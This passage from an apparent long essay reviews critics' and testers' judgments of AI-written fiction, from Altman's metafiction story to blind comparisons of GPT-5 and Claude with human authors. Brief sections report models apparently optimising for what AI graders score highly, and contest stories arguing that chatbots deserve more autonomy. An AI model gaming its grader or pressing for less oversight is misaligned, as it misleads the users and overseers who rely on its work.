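Feldman objects to the kind of metafiction the story uses. He told Vulture that mid-twentieth-century metafiction tended to leave readers unsure whether they were themselves caught in someone else's story, and he finds no such philosophical urgency in this one. The narrator reassures the reader, telling "you" that you have a heart and that your griefs are your own, and doubts only its own existence.

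How charitably a critic reads the story can greatly change what they make of the marigolds. Phelan was merciless about Kai, who plants them too early, loses them to frost and shrugs that "some things don't mind the cold". Phelan pointed out that marigolds do mind it, so Kai ought to learn. Michel wondered whether any other plant would have done just as well. Mostly it would, provided that frost kills it. But repeating the same mistake every year and shrugging it off makes Kai more like a person than anyone else in the story. The marigolds are also one of the few details that the story picks up again and uses, returning "defiantly orange" in the final paragraph.

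The prompt may explain some of the story's faults. Tracy Chevalier, another of the novelists The Guardian asked, said that a request for metafiction was typical of a "tech bro" and bound to produce "self-referential navel gazing". Michel thinks Altman chose shrewdly, because readers who expect metafiction about AI will forgive a robotic voice and won't look for scenes or conversation. The story has only four short lines of speech, even counting what Mila types. Mills, in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, had seen the same pattern earlier in 2025, when the samples of creative writing by DeepSeek's model that spread online were all about AI. Mills concluded that the exciting part was the AI rather than the writing.

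### Pastiche and a phrase from Nabokov

The American author Dave Eggers called the story's kind of writing "pastiche garbage" in an email to The San Francisco Standard, quoted in *Should AI Write Fiction?* (Sherrer, 2025). Eggers also wrote that AI creative writing doesn't exist, because art comes from the human soul. He was objecting to all machine writing, so a different story from Altman would not have changed his view.

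Norman, writing in The Drift, directs the charge at this story specifically. Altman had written that the model got the "vibe of metafiction" right, and Norman replies that Trump Tower gets the vibe of Versailles right in the same way. He thinks the narrator does what people expect of such stories, with nothing observed or felt behind it. The gloomy computer and the intrusive author are both stock figures, and Norman suggests that the pronoun slip comes from the narrator trying to be both at once.

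One of the story's most admired phrases, "a democracy of ghosts", is also the best evidence of pastiche. The narrator calls itself this when explaining that it answered Mila as it did because "a hundred thousand voices agreed". Roon said that a stranger who posted that line would have earned a follow. Vladimir Nabokov had used the phrase in his 1957 novel *Pnin*, whose hero doesn't believe in an autocratic God but does believe, "dimly", in a democracy of ghosts.

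Critics interpret the phrase very differently. Norman thinks the narrator lifted it and finds it perhaps the only interesting metafictional moment in the piece. Ingram says it appears to be an allusion. Michel says it can't be called an allusion, because the model doesn't mean anything by it. Its sound reminded Baddiel of a Bob Dylan line about the ghost of electricity that he has always considered meaningless.

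Baddiel is wrong about the phrase's meaning, at least. As Iversen explains on Project Narrative, the ghosts are all the absent people whose words went into the model, and together they vote on what it will write next. This is a good description of how a language model works, and it isn't what the phrase means in *Pnin*. If a novelist had knowingly given the phrase this new meaning, critics would probably have admired it. Outsiders can't tell whether the model reproduced a memorised phrase or arrived at the same three words independently, though the first is more likely with a phrase this unusual. Either way, the line deserves less credit for invention but works just as well.

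Iversen enjoys the irony that the narrator says it was told to be original, yet its best line is a borrowed phrase. He also noticed that Altman's prompt contains no such instruction, and infers that OpenAI gave the model further instructions that the public can't see. Companies often do this, so he may be right. But the narrator may have invented the instruction, since it also reports a technician's remark about the smell of the server room, which nobody takes as evidence of a real technician. Phelan suggests a simpler explanation, that the words "literary" and "metafictional" in the prompt already imply originality.

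Cortés thinks good writing needs some "intentional dialogue" with a writer's influences, a standard the model can't meet whatever it writes. ArtReview connects this to OpenAI's use of copyrighted books, and notes that within two days of Altman's post the company was lobbying the US government for AI's "freedom to learn" from such material. The complaint about the company is serious, but readers who share it don't necessarily dislike the story. Winterson also wants technology companies to pay artists, and she found the story beautiful.

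### Whether the author's identity changes the verdict

Michel's strongest claim about the story's admirers is that nobody would have cared about it if it had appeared in a literary magazine under a human name. In Counter Craft, Michel accuses Winterson of loving "the idea of loving an AI story" and finds only one half-hearted paragraph about the story's content in Winterson's article. Michel is guessing at Winterson's motive, and admits to probably having biases too.

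Some readers are biased in the other direction. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Thinks This ChatGPT Short Story Is Beautiful* argues that ChatGPT can't give words meaning without intent. Norman can't care about the narrator's grief because the model doesn't care. The programmer Simon Willison was unwilling to put effort into reading something that no other person had put effort into checking. These are reasonable grounds for not reading AI fiction, but they apply equally to good and bad AI stories, so they don't help decide whether this model writes better than the last.

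Nearly all the critics who imagined a human author for the story described a student or young writer. Shamsie pictured a master's student and said she would never have suspected AI. Michel might have guessed an undergraduate who had read a lot of Reddit and perhaps one collection by David Foster Wallace. Max Read thought of a smart student who reads only young-adult fiction, and said he would probably be impressed if a 19-year-old had written it. Iversen found it overwrought in a way that would be interesting in a young person's first attempt.

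The critics differ over how excited they would be if a student had written the story. Shamsie would be thrilled, while Michel doubts that it would get past the first readers at a decent literary magazine. Phelan wouldn't put it in an anthology. They rate its quality fairly similarly, and well below the work of an accomplished author. The comparison with a student is also slightly too generous, because teachers admire a student's story partly for what the student might write next.

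The Irish Times' *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) argues that it's a mistake to judge the story as if it had appeared in The Stinging Fly, an Irish literary magazine, and that AI stories call for "a new type of literacy". Iversen shows what this might involve. He thinks the more important narrative is Altman's post, in which a chief executive tells the public that his own product has moved him, in the same month that OpenAI signed its largest funding round so far. Phelan adds that Altman didn't mention learning anything about grief. This reading of the post is persuasive, but the story's prose is no worse if it helped OpenAI raise money.

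### One story, chosen by its seller

Altman never said how many attempts the story took, and the number matters a great deal. If a model writes something this good once in every 20 attempts, one attempt has a 5% chance of producing such a story, ten have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and fifty have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50). Readers cannot tell the number of attempts from the 1,172 words themselves, and they have only Altman's word that he used one prompt and that nobody edited the result.

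From a single story, critics can't tell whether the model chose a detail to suit that story or uses it habitually. The hum of the servers is a reasonable image in one story, but it would look more like a habit if it turned up in thirty stories out of fifty, along with a woman called Mila. More samples would also have helped a lot to answer Michel's question about whether the marigolds were there for a reason.

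The critics aren't a representative sample of readers either. Some volunteered, presumably because they had something to say, and newspapers approached others because they were well known, so counting the favourable and unfavourable reviews would show very little. The critics also knew that a machine had written the story, and such labels can shift people's judgments considerably, as the experiment with Queneau's bus anecdotes showed. Only tests that hide who wrote a story can show how much of the praise or contempt was a response to the prose.

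*They Took My Job* describes two rough comparisons using the same prompt. After the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissed the story as "obvious slop", someone challenged him to do better, and he wrote his own. Roon found the model's story more compelling, but admitted to not being "an objective party". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that an attempt by R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was "clearly worse on most levels". The second comparison is at least with another model, but both used a single pair of stories and a judge who knew where they came from.

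A close reading can still establish a good deal about the story, because anyone can check the reading against the text. Whoever wrote the story, its twist is in the first sentence and the selenium passage is just as good. If Altman's account of the prompt is accurate, the story also shows that the model could, at least once, keep up a conceit for more than a thousand words and write a few lines that hostile professionals liked.

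The story's faults may be more informative than its merits. Altman had every reason to pick a good sample, so if there were other stories, they were probably worse on average, and even the one he chose had a spoiled twist. This assumes that he chose well. He picked the story that struck him, and if there were others, Michel or Shamsie might have found a better one.

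## What writers and testers found in released models

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people could test it with their own prompts and rerun them if the first answer looked like a fluke. Some of the reports that followed are careful, while others are one person's impression of a text or two. They also cover different tasks, such as inventing a story, writing clear business prose and imitating a particular writer or publication, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at another.

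### GPT-5 and literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published a test of GPT-5 in the month of its release. He found that the model's literary prose could sound impressive but make no sense, and that Anthropic's Claude still rated it as literature. Heilig hypothesises that OpenAI trained GPT-5 against automated judges, so it learned to write what other language models score highly rather than what people find coherent. He inferred this from the models' behaviour, without inside knowledge of OpenAI's training.

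Sentences of this kind are easy to find. Kate's review for the writing-software company Novelcrafter, *How Good is GPT-5 for Writing Fiction?*, prints a scene by GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of the model, in which "clouds mulled like soup". The phrase sounds warm and murky, but mulling means heating a drink such as wine with spices, which doesn't describe clouds or soup.

Heilig later tested how OpenAI's models judge prose, according to an AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and the man sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them many times, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases such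 as "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models rated such phrases highly, even with reasoning switched on, and the effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest model in March 2026.

The starting text was deliberately flat, so a judge that prefers strange sentences to dull ones might still prefer good prose to both. A model can also rate bad prose highly without writing it. The follow-up therefore supports one half of Heilig's hypothesis, that a language model is a poor judge of this kind of writing, but it can't show that OpenAI used such judges to train GPT-5 to write.

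The weakness is also older than GPT-5. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had models rate sentences, including meaningless ones such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity", from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The models' ratings were too high. This supports Heilig in one way, because his explanation needs judges that overrate such writing, and they existed well before August 2025. But it also means a model can overrate it without the training he suspects.

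After Heilig published his first test, GPT began to describe some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He thought this suggested that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. That is possible, but the phrases were public by then and may simply have been in newer models' training text, and either way they no longer make a fair test.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher quoted in The Star, agrees that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment but is not convinced that people are so different. The essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* discusses a prize-winning story published in the magazine Granta. The essayist suspects an AI wrote it because its metaphors make no literal sense, but admits that people write incoherent metaphors too, and is more troubled that a story this bad was praised for "lyrical precision". Whoever wrote it, the judges accepted the metaphors.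 Nonsense is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote something, though it is still a good reason to think the writing is bad.

### What fiction writers made of GPT-5

Novelcrafter's review was much more favourable to the full GPT-5. Kate, who writes about intimate relationships, and her colleague Corey, who writes hard-boiled science fiction, tried four versions on a livestream. Kate's favourite test is an open-ended prompt that implies a genre without naming it. The printed samples seem to share a premise, in which a woman called Doreen has tea at a garden centre during an alien invasion, though the GPT-5 Chat sample doesn't mention the aliens.

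| Version | Kate's opinion | From its sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Her favourite; funny, but short of description | "Gerry couldn't spot a saucer if it landed in his cuppa." |
| GPT-5 mini | A better opening than Chat's; stilted dialogue | "then the pigeons went odd" |
| GPT-5 Chat | Bland and stilted, with a dull opening | geraniums "like red waterfalls" |
| GPT-5 nano | No dialogue punctuation; more description | "steam rose in shy curls" |

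The line about Gerry works as a joke because it uses both meanings of "saucer" and sounds like something a person in a garden centre might say about a husband. GPT-5's sample is almost entirely dialogue, which suited Corey because he writes a lot of it. He also found GPT-5 the best of the four at imitating his style. Kate called it the first GPT model in a long time that she had been excited to work with.

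A different prompt could have changed the ranking. Corey later got decent prose out of GPT-5 mini by giving it his own passages leading up to the scene. Novelcrafter also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI writing software and benefits when novelists think the models are good. But its customers can connect any model they like, and Kate told them not to bother using nano for prose or paying for Chat.

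That advice about Chat may help explain why reports on GPT-5's prose were so contradictory, since readers could have been judging different models. GPT-5 Chat was the version in ChatGPT, while the one Kate liked was hard to access at first. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, complained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that someone who asks "GPT-5" a question sometimes gets the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. The model could even change during a conversation.

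*GPT-4o is superior to GPT-5 when it comes to creative writing*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, contains complaints about GPT-5's writing. The user who started it has depression and used GPT-4o to develop stories that nobody else would read. OpenAI had promised better writing, so this user had high hopes for GPT-5, but found it much less creative. One reply called the new model a major disappointment. These complaints show that some people wanted something from a story that GPT-5 wasn't giving them, but not how common the disappointment was, because people who are happy with a new model have little reason to start a thread about it.

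The same user praised GPT-5 for having almost no censorship, but Kate warned that its filters could flag even a mention of violence. They may have used different versions or asked for very different scenes.

### Imitating a writer's voice

AI Sidequest's *GPT-5 versus GPT-4o*, by the language writer known as Grammar Girl, is the most useful comparison of the two models because it separates kinds of writing and includes samples from both.

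One test was to write a letter asking a city councillor to repair potholes. GPT-4o's letter was longer and more emotional, and opened with the hope that the message "finds you well". GPT-5's asked for an inspection and a timeline. Grammar Girl would rather receive GPT-5's letter but wasn't sure it would get the road repaired any faster, and gave no clear verdict.

To test imitation, Grammar Girl had each model study about 30 past newsletter items, write a style guide, and finish a new item about AI in China from notes and an opening paragraph. GPT-4o "completely failed". GPT-5 did much better, and almost none of its text sounded like AI to the person whose voice it was copying. That judgment is slightly generous, because GPT-5's headline, in which the AI race "isn't just local", uses the same formula as the start of GPT-4o's continuation, in which China "isn't just building AI models". Many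 readers now associate this formula with chatbots.

Grammar Girl also ran more tests than appear in the newsletter, and the results varied a lot. Grammar Girl estimated that GPT-5 got between 40% and 80% of the way to the right voice, and GPT-4o between 0% and 75%. These percentages are impressions, but the ranges overlap, so someone who ran each model once might have seen GPT-4o at its best and GPT-5 at its worst, and reported the opposite result.

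GPT-5's best version was still much worse than the published item. It tried to cover everything in the notes, and it lacked the framing and analysis that Grammar Girl had worked out only by struggling with the piece for about an hour. A model can apparently learn a writer's style without learning what that writer would find worth saying.

The newsletter called its fiction test a party trick. The prompt asked for a short story that Grammar Girl would love, based on what the model knew about its user. In GPT-4o's story, an editor called Marla follows a trail of punctuation marks to a haunted typesetting machine and saves the world by typing a sentence with a semicolon. In GPT-5's, a teacher keeps real commas in a desk drawer. A boy takes one for a sentence that feels too fast, and when he puts it in, the words slow down and the rain outside seems to pause. Grammar Girl found GPT-5's story creative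 and decently written, and GPT-4o's amateurish. GPT-5's is better because its magic does what a comma does, whereas the semicolon in GPT-4o's story could have been almost any punctuation mark.

The comma story came from GPT-5 without thinking, which counts against a rumour that only the "thinking" version had received the writing upgrade. This evidence comes from only one pair of stories.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick admires a GPT-5 paragraph in which the first letters of the sentences spell "This is a Big Deal". Each sentence is exactly one word longer than the last, and most of the words in a sentence start with the same letter. The phrase has 14 letters, and the final sentence does have 14 words, nearly all the important ones beginning with L. The planning is impressive, but that sentence ends with "lifting lives and labor limitlessly worldwide", which no one would write without a constraint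 to satisfy. A program could check everything that is difficult about the paragraph, but not the wording, which is weak.

### GPT-6 Astra

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reviewers were mostly interested in what it could do at work. OpenAI had promised documents that follow a user's templates, but Creator Economy reports that Astra ignored some rules in the newsletter author's very specific format for podcast production, even after the author removed outdated and conflicting instructions. Claude Fable and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had followed the rules. The author had planned to move every ChatGPT task to Astra, and calls this fault "more of a deal breaker" than Astra's lack of persistence.

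Astra did much better at the online publication Every. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, Parrott reports that Astra wrote the first draft of Every's review of Astra in one attempt, and that her colleague Dan Shipper thought she had written it. This was an accidental blind test with one reader, who presumably knew her work well. But Parrott is a staff writer there, and a review in her usual style would naturally look like hers. Shipper might have been harder to fool if he had known that one of two drafts came from a machine.

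These results don't necessarily conflict, because imitating a voice and following instructions are different skills. A model can write a convincing review in a colleague's voice and still break the fourth rule on a list. Parrott also found that Astra tended to add unnecessary text. Three days after the release, Kate Lee wrote in Every's newsletter that the team was split between Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and that the model that is harder to steer might produce a stronger draft.

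Astra's gains look clearest in business prose. The customer OpenAI quoted at the launch praised Astra's clear and concise reports. Model ML scored Astra at 86.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 80.00 for "banker writing" in slide decks. Bankers' slides need to state the point quickly and get the figures right, so a higher score for them is no reason to expect better short stories.

There is much less evidence about Astra's fiction. Sudowrite, which sells AI software to novelists, published *New AI Model* (2026) two days after the launch. The notice describes early tests as promising and says Astra sounds "a bit more human than prior GPTs". That is restrained praise for a vendor announcing a new product, which makes it more believable. Sudowrite also admits that it still has a lot to learn about how the model handles long fiction. It hoped that Astra's instruction-following would keep a novel's details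 consistent between chapters, but Creator Economy's trouble with a podcast format is not encouraging on that point.

The reviewer Matthew Berman (2026), who had early access, called Astra the best model he had ever used, but was less excited about its prose. He wrote that the prose had lost much of its "AI smell", although some remained. He didn't say whether he meant stories, emails or both.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

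OpenAI released an update in mid-November 2026 and advertised it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as "a new standard for professional work". Zhang (2026) tested the new Astra for the Chinese technology site ifanr in *深度实测 GPT-6.2* and found it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design, but weak at writing, long tasks and communicating with the user.

Zvi Mowshowitz found that most feedback on the update was negative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that the model can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wants, and that it is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly". This closely resembles Heilig's complaint about GPT-5, but Mowshowitz is describing the model's general behaviour and not its stories, so it isn't a second observation of the same fault. In a post that Mowshowitz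 reproduces, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", which may matter more to a novelist who wants a collaborator than a few better sentences.

### Novelists on Claude

Robin Sloan, who wrote the novel *Mr. Penumbra's 24-Hour Bookstore*, is the best-known writer to have praised Claude Fable, which he was using to write code. He doesn't usually feel any need to enthuse about AI models, but in *Fable is very good* (Sloan, 2026) he compares this one to the starship Enterprise for its combination of mass and grace. He organises his code in deliberately odd ways, and Fable picked these up almost at once and continued in the same style.

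That is a kind of style imitation, and Sloan explains why it doesn't carry over to fiction. Even the strangest JavaScript function, he writes, contains far fewer choices than a paragraph of prose. He says Fable "can't match my writing style", and he thinks no model of this kind will, because it would have to simulate a whole person with a body and a history. His judgment of Fable deserves some weight because he is a practised novelist who uses the model. His claim about what such models will never do is a prediction, and Grammar Girl's results suggest that they can partly imitate a newsletter voice, at least. Sloan also wonders how Anthropic's huge investment in coding affects Fable's other abilities.

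So Sloan's enthusiasm doesn't count as a novelist changing his mind about AI fiction. A writer who had dismissed earlier models but found a newer model's stories worth reading would be more persuasive than a new admirer, especially if they published those stories. An enthusiast who gave up on a model after drafting with it for a few months would also be more persuasive.

Other writers care more about how Claude helps with planning. thehuman2ai's *Claude Opus 4.6 for book writing* (2026) summarises a video in which the Nerdy Novelist, a YouTube channel for authors, tested Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, on outlines, prose passages, dialogue, newsletters and search-friendly articles. The model could produce an outline of up to 17,000 words in one go, enough to plan a whole novel in detail. That is useful if the plan is good, but a writer who has to read 17,000 words to find that the middle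 doesn't work may not save much time.

In the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, posted by networked, the writer Gwern reports that a large share of the contest's stories can be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless they are and why people should give them more autonomy. A single prompt would not reveal this pattern, and most of the judges had not noticed it while reading the semifinalists. Gwern may be seeing some allegories that aren't there, since almost any story about a powerless character can be read this way. But if the pattern is real, it is a serious limitation for a writer of fiction. Altman had asked for a story about AI, but these models may be returning to the subject unprompted.

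## Blind comparisons judged by people

Altman's critics knew that a machine had written the story about grief, and Kate and Grammar Girl knew which model had produced each sample. Judges in blind tests don't know who or what wrote the text they are reading. Some of these tests compare AI fiction with fiction by people, and others rank models against each other. GPT-5 did surprisingly well against novelists but rather badly against older OpenAI models.

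### Four fantasy novelists against GPT-5

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories on his blog, each about a demon and about 350 words long. Lawrence (2025), in *So ... is AI writing any good?*, told visitors that experienced authors had written some of the stories and GPT-5 the rest. Visitors voted on whether each story was by AI, then rated it from one to five stars. Lawrence did not name the human authors until the results. They were Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence himself, who have sold around 15 million books between them.

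About 3,000 people voted on the origin of the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reported that the public was right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided about two. GPT-5 wrote the highest-rated story, and its four stories also had the higher average rating. One of the other authors took the test and got four out of five guesses wrong, and that author's two favourites were both by GPT-5. (PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* puts the number of voters at 964, which is probably an earlier count.)

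The many votes show fairly precisely what Lawrence's visitors thought of these eight stories, but eight is a very small sample. With four stories on each side, GPT-5 would have had the higher average about half the time even if it wrote exactly as well as the novelists. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a newsletter post enthusiastic about AI writing, exaggerates the result in its subtitle, which claims that three in four readers preferred AI. The post itself reports only that GPT-5 wrote three of the four highest-rated stories.

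In the winning story, a demon in a plum-coloured suit licks the glass of a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets", lets the narrator buy it a coffee, and asks for a name to be spoken aloud. The next morning, the news shows an empty chair behind the President's desk. One of Lawrence's commenters didn't understand the chair, but the name was presumably the President's. The plot is a neat idea for so short a story, but the prose is weaker. Licking glass is an odd way to taste the air, and nothing in the story explains what secrets the air might hold.

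The competition was not very strong either. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, calls only one of the eight stories competent and most of the others atrocious, including some by people. The competent one is Lawrence's own, in which people are tenants of their bodies and demons can evict them for damaging the property. The victim's offence is a mullet. The story is the funniest of the eight and keeps developing its joke in new ways, which GPT-5's comic story about a demon who wants tea and biscuits doesn't really do.

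Lawrence had warned that his authors mostly write long series of novels, and that they wrote these pieces fairly quickly. One invited author declined because short fiction wasn't their strength. Lawrence chose flash fiction because he wanted to test AI where he expected a close contest. He thought people would have won easily with 20,000-word novellas, and nobody would have learned much. This is a sensible way to look for a model's limits, but it means that GPT-5's stories were compared with those of famous novelists working in a form they rarely use. Several commenters who write flash fiction wished that he had recruited specialists.

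The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings. Visitors voted on whether a story was by AI immediately before they rated it, so those who had just decided that it was might have given it fewer stars. A large majority thought that Wurts's story was by AI. It is full of words like "granddam", and it has a good twist, in which the islanders turn out to be the demons that the river was keeping in. Suspicion may have lowered its rating, but outsiders can't check because Lawrence kept the human authors' individual scores private to spare them embarrassment.

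Lawrence's main result was that the public as a whole did no better than chance, but some readers did much better. The LessWrong post *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart* describes a perfect score, reached easily and with confidence. The chance of guessing every answer correctly is 1 in 256, so about four in a thousand people guessing at random would get a perfect score. This reader gave reasons for each choice, which makes luck less likely.

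### Prompted and fine-tuned imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, October 2025) reported a much more careful experiment, which compared language models with 28 trained writers at imitating famous authors. All but one of the writers were students or graduates of leading American MFA programmes (master's degrees in creative writing), and the other had a doctoral background in English. Many had published in good literary magazines.

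The writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. Each set of instructions contained 20 excerpts by one of 50 authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. Each writer received $75 for up to 450 words and had no time limit. This produced 150 pairs of one human passage and one AI passage.

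For 30 living authors, the researchers also tried fine-tuning, which here means extra training on one author's complete works. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. The training data excluded the original passages used for the test. Each model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with three human imitations of the same author.

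The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers with no special training in writing judged the pairs blind. The writers never saw their own work. Judges chose which passage was better written. In separate comparisons, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. If judges choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The study divides the first by the second, so

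odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. A ratio of 8.16 means that judges chose the AI passage 74% of the time, rather than the 89% that odds of eight to one would imply. In this table, the percentages for fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for prompted models are calculated with the formula.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
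|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, closeness of style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Lay readers, closeness of style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The results for prompted models matter most for the laboratories' claims, because these are the models people can buy. Experts found the human passage better written almost three times as often as the AI passage, while lay readers slightly preferred the AI passage. Marco and colleagues' two groups had mostly judged different stories, but these experts and lay readers judged the same pairs, so their disagreement must come from differences between the readers.

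But the lay readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were good. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For the quality of prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the lay readers. The 57% is therefore an average of differing judgments, and weak evidence of what any one reader would choose.

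*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which used 131 lay judges, describes the reasons that lay readers and experts gave for their choices. Lay readers liked passages that were clear, well organised and "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. The paper also states that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, which appears to contradict the 73% implied by the table. The most likely explanation is that the 82.7% figure counts each pair once, by the majority vote of three expert judges, since it equals 124 out of 150 pairs.

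Pangram, the detector of AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This fits the evidence that much of what readers recognise as AI style comes from post-training, because a fairly small amount of further training on a novelist's books seems to have removed it. Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, including the generation of 100,000 words of raw text.

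Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages, though the experts' preference on quality was modest. It was between about 52% and 63%, allowing for the study's margin of error, and was based on only 30 AI passages. But nobody selected those passages for quality, and when both groups' votes are pooled, AI did better than the human writers for 28 of the 30 authors. This is good evidence that a specially trained GPT-4o could match promising young writers at this task.

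The task favoured the machine. The writers were imitating someone else, which most of them presumably don't do in their own work. They had 20 excerpts to learn from, while a fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The instructions also described the events of each passage in detail, so nobody had to invent a story. The quality comparisons did not include the original authors' passages, so they can only show that the model wrote better than an MFA student imitating an author such as Han Kang.

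Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred some AI passages. Many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. They then began to value the process and intention behind writing more than its polish. This shift is understandable, but it makes the view that human writing is better much harder to test.

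### The New York Times quiz

The models in that experiment were already old when the results came out. In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that compared a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with published authors. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked the one they preferred in each pair. For each pair, Claude had received the human passage and written its own version in its own voice.

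Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as support for their findings, because more than 86,000 readers took it and 54% preferred the AI text. The results for individual passages are less impressive for Claude. The LessWrong post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists them:

| Human passage | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
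| *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| "The Fish" (a poem) | 52% | 48% |

These average about 51% for Claude, not 54%, perhaps because the post records an earlier stage of the voting. Claude's lead depends on *The Demon-Haunted World*, a science book by Carl Sagan. Without it, only fiction and poetry remain, and the human authors win by about 52% to 48%. A near tie with Hilary Mantel and Cormac McCarthy would still be remarkable if it meant that Claude wrote as well as they do.

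There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude chose the human passages, and that not all of them are especially good. They also come from longer works, where readers would know who is speaking and why it matters, whereas Claude could write each of its paragraphs to stand alone. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short passages don't need to stay coherent for long, and that longer ones would probably favour people, at least for now.

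The LessWrong post compares the pairs closely. The *Earthsea* passage, in which a wizard's power upsets the balance of the world, ends with "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is physically true and also makes the moral point. Claude's version, about healers, claims that a fever brought down "will rise again somewhere" but gives the reader no reason to believe it. That criticism is fair. The post is harsher on the rival to *Wolf Hall*, in which a man writes letters with several meanings at once because someone who spoke plainly "would not speak for long". That line is as good as most of the rest of either passage, and one commenter on the post defended the whole paragraph.

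### What hidden labels leave in place

Readers in a blind test can still guess who wrote what. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read argues that preference tests mostly measure these guesses, because people want to prefer human writing and so choose whichever passage sounds human to them. If they expect AI prose to be strange or clumsy, they will mistake a difficult human passage for AI and a smooth AI passage for human. Read cites a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which people correctly identified whether poems were written by humans or AI only 46.6% of the time. This is slightly worse than chance, which suggests that they could see a difference but misjudged which poems were human.

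This may explain some of the lay readers' choices, but the evidence is mixed. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested how labels affect ratings of short fiction. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI 4.52, and those with no label 4.37. Read would expect the human label to score higher than the AI label, but he wouldn't expect unlabelled stories to score lowest. None of the differences was statistically reliable, though with only about 250 readers, whose ratings varied a good deal, the experiment could easily have missed a small preference for stories labelled as human. It didn't find the large effect that Haverals and Martin found when readers chose between two passages, possibly because people care more about a label when they have to choose.

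Read's idea may apply better to experts, but in the opposite direction. In the MFA experiment, experts were much less likely to choose a prompted passage when Pangram was more confident that a machine had written it. The effect was much weaker among lay readers. An expert who recognises AI prose can mark it down for being AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detectability and the experts' preferences, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could be unmeasured faults or prejudice, and the experiment can't separate the two.

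AI stories can differ from human ones even when most readers can't tell them apart. *StoryScope* (2026) collected 10,272 human stories and had five models write to matching prompts. The researchers then trained a program to tell the human stories from the AI ones by their narrative choices rather than their wording. It scored 93.9% on a standard measure of accuracy, even after the researchers had edited the stories to change their style. The five models' stories also resembled one another, while human stories tended to have rarer combinations of features. A reader who sees only one 350-word story can't notice that thousands of others make the same choices.

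Models can apparently recognize AI prose too. Lawrence asked ChatGPT in a fresh session which of his eight stories were by AI, and it did badly even though it had written half of them. Fifteen months later, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the leading models identify AI prose about as well as Pangram does. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, two of these models also named the right company 98% of the time. If models can do this, people with enough practice may learn to do it too, and then blind tests will no longer hide the source of a text from expert judges.

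### Expert writers rank the models

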